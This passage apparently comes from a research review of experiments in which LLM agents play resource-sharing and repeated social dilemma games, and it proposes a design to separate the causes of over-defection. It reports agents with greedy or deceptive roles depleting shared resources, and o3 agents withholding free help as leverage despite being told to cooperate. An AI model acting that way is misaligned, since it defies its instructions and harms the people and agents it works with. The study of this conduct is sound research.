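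Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and got similar results, including 71 tons for GPT-4o. They also tested GPT-4o mini, whose agents emptied the lake in the first month and caught only 20 tons each. They then added one sentence saying that the lake would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount. With that sentence, GPT-4o mini's agents caught the full 120 tons each. The agents had the same goal in both conditions, so the goal alone doesn't explain the heavy fishing. But all five agents received the sentence at once, so it may have helped them coordinate as well as do the arithmetic. In another replication, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

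Discussion could also correct an agent that overfished. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It caught too much in the first month, then cut back after the others objected, and the lake lasted all twelve months in every run. The agents averaged 96 tons with very little inequality, so GPT-4o mini must have caught far more than the 20 tons it got among its own copies. GPT-4o mini also cut back when grouped with four GPT-4 Turbo agents, but that lake lasted less than four months on average. A group of three GPT-4o mini agents and two DeepSeek agents emptied the lake in the first month.

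### Newer models and harsher scarcity

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishing game where each agent needs 7 tons a round to stay in the group. In the easiest setting, the lake can supply 50 tons a round and the five agents need only 35. Even so, more than a quarter of the groups without self-made laws failed to last all twelve rounds. In two harsher settings, where the lake's capacity shrinks over time, only 20% of the groups without such laws lasted.

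In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five agents, so self-interest can conflict directly with the group's survival. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove one named member. Without added instructions, agents approved their own removal in 34% of votes. When instructed to act in their own interest, they did so in only 2.5%. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, this instruction raised approval for removing someone else by 13 percentage points. An egoist would refuse its own removal and might well support a rival's when food is short, so in this setting the instruction moved the agents toward rational egoism, with no sign that they harmed themselves.

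### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested a selfish role. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The fifth agent's prompt describes a newcomer who wants to expand a business, is willing to break rules, and doesn't care whether any fish are left in the future.

In the three versions of the game combined, the share of groups that preserved the resource fell from 53% to 33%. All the fishing groups survived, but all the pasture and pollution groups collapsed, usually soon after the newcomer arrived. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a large catch and reduced it after talking to the others.

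In the fishing game, GPT-4o's average income was higher with the newcomer (81 tons) than without it (71 tons). This is possible because GPT-4o's agents normally left so many fish uncaught that a greedier member could take more without harming the lake. The published comparison suggests that the newcomer lowered average income from 109 tons, but that baseline matches GPT-4 Turbo's result, not GPT-4o's.

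Piatti and colleagues don't report the newcomer's own income, so the experiment doesn't show whether greed increased it. The newcomer also wasn't clearly pursuing its long-term interest. Its general instructions were to maximize long-run income, but its assigned role was not to care about the future of its only source of income. A rational egoist would have to ignore that part of the role.

### A role that orders the agent to hoard

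*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim with four agents. In each game, one agent played one of six uncooperative roles, such as making threats, deceiving the others or panic buying. Before the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the role, each with a message and an amount to take in every turn. The system discarded plans that broke the rules, chose the best of the rest, and revised it during the game.

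The greedy role instructs the agent to ignore sustainability, refuse any compromise, empty the resource as quickly as possible and aim for more than 200 units in total. In the sample plan, the agent takes 25 units in each of the first five turns and the last 20 over the next two, for an expected total of 145.

One uncooperative agent in a group of four can be enough to ruin a shared resource. Groups of four cooperative GPT-5 Mini agents lasted all twelve rounds and earned 120 units each. Groups with one uncooperative member lasted six rounds and averaged 55 units across all six uncooperative roles. In tests with GPT-4.1 Mini, the greedy role was one of the two that destroyed the resource fastest.

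Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe their roles as ways for an agent to maximize its own gain at the group's expense. They report only average gains, though, so their results don't show whether the greedy agent benefited. The sample plan would work only if the other agents took less. Suppose the lake starts with 100 units and the three partners keep taking 10 each, as in the cooperative groups. If the greedy agent takes 25 a round, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and runs out in the fourth round, so the agent gets at most 100 units.

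A rational egoist with the same partners would take 20 units a round. The group's total catch would be 50, the lake would refill to 100 every time, and the egoist would collect 240 units over twelve rounds, twice as much as a cooperative agent. Taking just 5 more each round would reduce its total by at least 140 units.

The greedy agent therefore over-defects if its partners don't adjust, but the mistake is in its instructions, which tell it to empty the lake and how much to take each turn. The agent has not misjudged its own interests by following them. To test its judgment, an experimenter would have to ask only for the highest possible total and let the agent choose between 20 and 25.

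## Experiments that separate possible causes

The greedy agent in the last fishing experiment emptied the lake because it was instructed to. The cause of over-defection is usually less obvious. An agent with a selfish role could defect too much for at least six reasons, and for each reason the agent should respond differently when the experimenter changes one feature of the game.

The model may be acting out a stock character, such as a swindler from fiction. Its play should then depend on how the character is described and hardly at all on the payoffs. Or it may be applying a result about the single prisoner's dilemma, that defection is the "dominant strategy", to a repeated one. It should then defect however likely another round is. A model that gives later rounds some weight, but too little, should cooperate once another round is likely enough, but the probability it needs should be higher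 than a rational egoist's.

If a model defects because it predicts that others will, it should cooperate once it has evidence that its partner reciprocates. If it defects to score higher than its partner, it should withhold help even when helping is free. If it defects because the prompt suggests that the experimenters want it to, hints about the expected result should change how it plays.

Many models also tend to cooperate, so telling them to be selfish may only remove cooperation that a rational egoist would not have offered.

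### Cooperation by default

In the collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six copies of a model start with 40 units each, and each copy contributes 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, there is a stated probability that all six lose whatever they have left. In one condition that probability is zero, so contributing lowers the contributor's payoff and helps nobody. The table gives the average total contribution per agent in that condition.

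| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

In the original prompt, the pool is called a "climate account" and the group "must" reach its target. Removing language like this made little difference. Adding a statement that only the agent's own cash payoff matters cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions almost to zero.

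Even with that sentence, the agents did not act like rational egoists. At a 10% risk, an agent that contributes nothing expects to keep 36 units even if the group misses its target, while one that pays a fair share keeps 20. Claude and Gemini agents still paid about 20 units each, which only a player who strongly dreaded losing everything would prefer. Knowing the better choice didn't help much either. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of two plans paid more at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

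At least part of this tendency comes from training. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared base versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with instruction-tuned versions, which have had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a four-player public goods game, the tuned versions contributed more in the first round. Tuning affected these first-round contributions more than model size, temperature or prompt framing did.

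### Withholding help that costs nothing

Other models withhold help even when they have no selfish role and nothing to gain by withholding it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and a steady supply of tasks that each require four pieces. Agents can request pieces, send copies of the pieces they hold, and submit finished tasks for $10,000 each. Messages are free, and a public directory lists who holds each piece. The prompt tells every agent to maximize the system's overall revenue and cooperate with the others.

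The best policy is simply to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that does this finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The next table shows the models' output as a percentage of that figure. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and his co-authors also ran versions in which the system either made all the requests or answered all of them.

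| Model | Agents do everything | System makes requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95% when the system answered requests, so it understood the tasks. It reached only 15% when its agents had to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at asking for it.

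Self-interest can't explain o3's behavior. Sending a piece doesn't reduce the sender's revenue, and should raise it if other agents return favors. In the ordinary game, each o3 agent completed an average of 3.4 tasks, compared with about 20 under full sharing. The agents failed to maximize group revenue, and the same behavior would also have failed to maximize their own.

Judging by the agents' private notes, o3 may have done this because it treated the game as a market, where giving something away weakens a bargaining position. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". An agent that applied the one-round solution of the prisoner's dilemma to a repeated game would be making a similar error, following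 a familiar pattern instead of the actual incentives.

An agent that wanted to beat the others would also withhold help, because help raises someone else's revenue. When the experimenters hid the other agents' revenues, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5 mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The same condition also hid public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece raised o3's output far more, by 191%, to about half the maximum. A piece is worth an average of $2,500 to a recipient who completes the task, so a strict rival that compared itself with the recipient would still have refused to send it. o3's response to such a small payment fits indifference or misplaced bargaining better than determined rivalry.

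The evidence is weaker for o3-mini than for o3. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over the requesting. Automatic requests give a willing sender no reason to send less, so the change must have disrupted o3-mini's play in some other way, and the 17% doesn't measure unwillingness alone. o3 answered only 60% of requests in the ordinary game, and the notes support the same conclusion as its scores.

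### Longer memory

An agent's expectations about its partner depend partly on how much of the past it can see. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied this from 0 to 80 earlier rounds for seven open models in four repeated games. The prompt asked the agents to aim for long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance of another round, which is a strong incentive to cooperate. Each pair or group consisted of copies of one model and played up to 500 rounds. Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. These are some of the cooperation rates:

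| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Without memory, nobody can reward or punish earlier moves, so a rational egoist defects. Mistral-7B's 66% cooperation rate in that condition is therefore too high for an egoist. An egoist who sees 80 past rounds has at least as much useful information as one who sees two, and can ignore the older rounds. The models that defected more also earned less. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its memory grew from 2 rounds to 80. Part of that loss came from its partner, a copy with the same long memory, which also cooperated less.

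Liu and his co-authors tested whether the length or the content of the record was responsible by keeping 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replacing all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This supports the idea that agents defect because they expect defection, but cooperation would also recover if the models were just continuing the pattern in their prompt.

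With a long record, the agents' written reasoning used fewer words about trust and mutual benefit than with a short one. It didn't become more fearful, since words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common. In the settings where cooperation survived, the reasoning contained more language about long-term consequences. To test whether such reasoning affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data.

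This result may not show that giving the future too little weight causes defection. Because 98% of the training samples ended in a decision to cooperate, the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the incentives. An agent that had learned to weigh the future would still defect when another round was unlikely or when its partner always defected.

Removing written reasoning often reduced the decline. In the game where reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation the most, the model cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision and in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues note that the reasoning often lists past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

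### Models trained to reason

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, and each copy gets 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish each other and a group where they can't. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally within each group. The prompt doesn't give the agents a goal.

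The chat models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and the reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini was the least cooperative. Its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases and earned 39.8 tokens a round, almost exactly the 40 they would have earned if all of them had free-ridden. Llama 3.3 70B agents earned 46.8, and would have earned 52 if they had all cooperated fully.

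These results show that free-riding hurt the groups, but an individual o1-mini agent may have had no better option. If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so contributing all 20 loses the agent 15.4 tokens overall. Each punishment token removes 3 tokens from the recipient, so an egoist would contribute if free-riding brought at least six extra punishment tokens. But 72% of the time, o1-mini's agents chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. The experimenters also scrambled the agents' identities every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. O1-mini was therefore probably right when it wrote, in the group without sanctions, that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff."

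Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size and training. The result is less clear within a single model, o3-mini, which contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning went with more cooperation, but the high setting had only one run, and nearly 30% of the contributions in that run were 5 tokens or fewer.

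Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, extended the comparison to six economic games and also found that reasoning models were less cooperative. Some of the games last a single round, where a rational egoist gives nothing, so less cooperation there means that reasoning moved the models closer to rational egoism. To show over-defection, reasoning models would have to defect in repeated games where cooperating would serve them better. *SODE* (2026) warns of this possibility in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but reasoning models can also act as a rational egoist would. In the gossip experiment, o4-mini helped only where doing so could benefit it.

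### The length of the game

A model that treats every round as a separate game will cooperate at the same rate however long the game lasts. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having six models play games with either a set chance of another round or a fixed number of rounds. On average, the models cooperated in 33.3% of their choices when the chance of another round was zero, 38.4% when it was 50%, and 37.8% when it was 75%. With exactly one, two or four rounds, the rates were 16.2%, 21.4% and 24.0%.

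Models cooperated twice as often when told there was a zero chance of another round as when told there was exactly one round, though the two descriptions mean the same thing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the mention of a future and not to its probability. Two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 100% of choices under the zero-chance description and 37.5% under the one-round description, and Claude 3.7 in 62.5% and 25%. The other four models averaged 9.4% and 8.6%.

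Those four models don't look like good egoists either. Cooperation should become more attractive when the chance of another round rises from 50% to 75%, because that crosses the 54% threshold for these payoffs, but their average cooperation rate fell from 20.4% to 13.8%. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 defected in more than 90% of their choices at every game length. This is consistent with one-round reasoning, but a pessimistic agent, or one that ignored the future, would play the same way.

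Teo found a similarly coarse response in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the largest model in that study. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens out of 20 when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but it almost never cut its contribution in an announced final round. Smaller models' contributions didn't differ between the two kinds of game.

Written reasoning about the future can also be wrong. In a rationale reproduced in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini correctly notes that the game has a 75% chance of ending after each round. It then infers an expected length of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.3, and decides to cooperate for the sake of its long-term score. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner earns an average of 4 points, while constant defection earns 5.3. An arithmetic mistake made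 the model too cooperative, but a reader who saw only its moves might have attributed the cooperation to patience or goodwill.

### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice for an egoist or a rival, whatever it believes about its partner or the future. A model that plays differently after such a change must therefore be reacting to how the prompt presents the game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. Across the ten scales, cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

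Each agent's prompt also included the sentence "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +22 | −21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +14 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +46 | −22 |
| Qwen3-235B | +91 | +68 |
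| Grok 4.20 | +44 | +30 |

With small numbers, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales too. An agent acting out a typical selfish character should cooperate less, and no strategic explanation predicts a reversal when only the units change.

The scenario may have contributed to the confusion, because the prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" could mean willing to help the police. Han and colleagues suggest other causes, including how models represent small decimals and differences in training, but say their design can't separate them. Backward induction also favors constant defection because the number of rounds was announced, so extra cooperation by a "selfish" agent isn't necessarily enlightened self-interest. A result for a selfish role at one payoff scale may not hold at another.

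### What the experimenter seems to want

In psychology, a demand effect occurs when participants do what they think the researcher hopes to see. In agents with selfish roles, this effect is hard to separate from role-playing, because "You are selfish" both describes a character and looks like a request for selfish moves. No published experiment seems to directly test demand effects, or awareness of being tested, in these agents.

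The neutral wording in the collective-risk game is the nearest thing to a control. It made little difference to how much agents contributed when the risk was zero, so pressure from words like "must" probably wasn't the main reason they contributed. But those agents weren't assigned a selfish role. Telling an agent that only its own payoff matters may signal which choice the experimenter wants, and the study had no matching condition in which only the group's payoff mattered.

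Hiding the name of the game is another partial control. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the two actions blue and yellow in one experiment, but a model could still recognize the game from its payoffs. The same prompt tells the model that it is a human with "limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which encourages imperfect play.

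A direct test of the demand effect would keep the role and payoffs fixed and add a sentence about the expected result. Some agents would read that the researchers expect people in this role to cooperate, and others would read that the researchers expect them to defect. Any difference in how the two groups played would measure the effect.

### A design that would tell the causes apart

Existing experiments mostly vary one factor, using agents without a selfish role. A better test would vary the instructions, the partner and the continuation probability together in one game. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, repeated at several payoff scales, with neutral labels for the actions. Each agent would receive one of three instructions: to maximize its own total points, to play a cunning and selfish strategist, or to get more points than the other player.

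Each partner would be a scripted program that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperates or always defects. The stated chance of another round would be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 95%, and half the agents would learn their partner's rule before playing. Running 100 games in each of the 90 combinations would take 9,000 games per model, slightly fewer than Phelps and Russell ran on each version of GPT-3.5.

An egoist that knows it is facing tit-for-tat should defect when the chance of another round is 40%, because constant defection earns an average of 3.7 points and constant cooperation earns 3.3. When the chance is 60%, it should cooperate, because constant cooperation earns an average of 5 points and constant defection earns 4.5. It should always defect against the other two programs. A pure rival should defect against all three programs at every probability.

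The agents would also state their beliefs, in separate calls so that answering doesn't influence their play. Each agent would estimate how likely its partner is to cooperate in the next round if the agent cooperates now, and how likely if it defects. Both estimates matter because an egoist cooperates only if its move changes what the partner does.

Two extra choices would help separate explanations that predict the same moves. In the first, the agent takes either 3 points now or 5 points in the next round, if there is one. At a 95% chance of continuing, waiting yields an average of 4.75 points, so an egoist would wait. In the second, the agent can give up 1 point to reduce the other player's score by 3 in a game that is about to end, which no egoist would do.

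| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Stock selfish character | The agent cooperates with tit-for-tat under the payoff instruction but defects in the selfish role, even when it knows the partner's rule. Describing the character as a patient investor changes its play. |
| One-round reasoning | The agent defects at every probability, even under the payoff instruction, but waits for the 5 points. It cooperates once the prompt lists the total earned by each plan. |
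| Too little weight on the future | The agent starts cooperating only at 80% or 95%, if at all, and takes the 3 points. |
| Expecting defection | The agent predicts that its partner will defect whatever it does. It cooperates after learning that the partner plays tit-for-tat. |
| Wanting to beat the other player | The agent plays the selfish role much like the rivalrous one, and pays to reduce the other player's score. |
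| Pleasing the experimenter | The agent's play follows the stated expectation, with the same role and payoffs. |
| Trained cooperation | The agent cooperates at 20% and 40%, or with the program that always cooperates. |

A model may defect for several reasons at once. For example, an agent might be both pessimistic and short-sighted. If it learned that its partner plays tit-for-tat, it would then cooperate at 80% but still defect at 60%, and the remaining gap would show how much of its defection comes from undervaluing later rounds.
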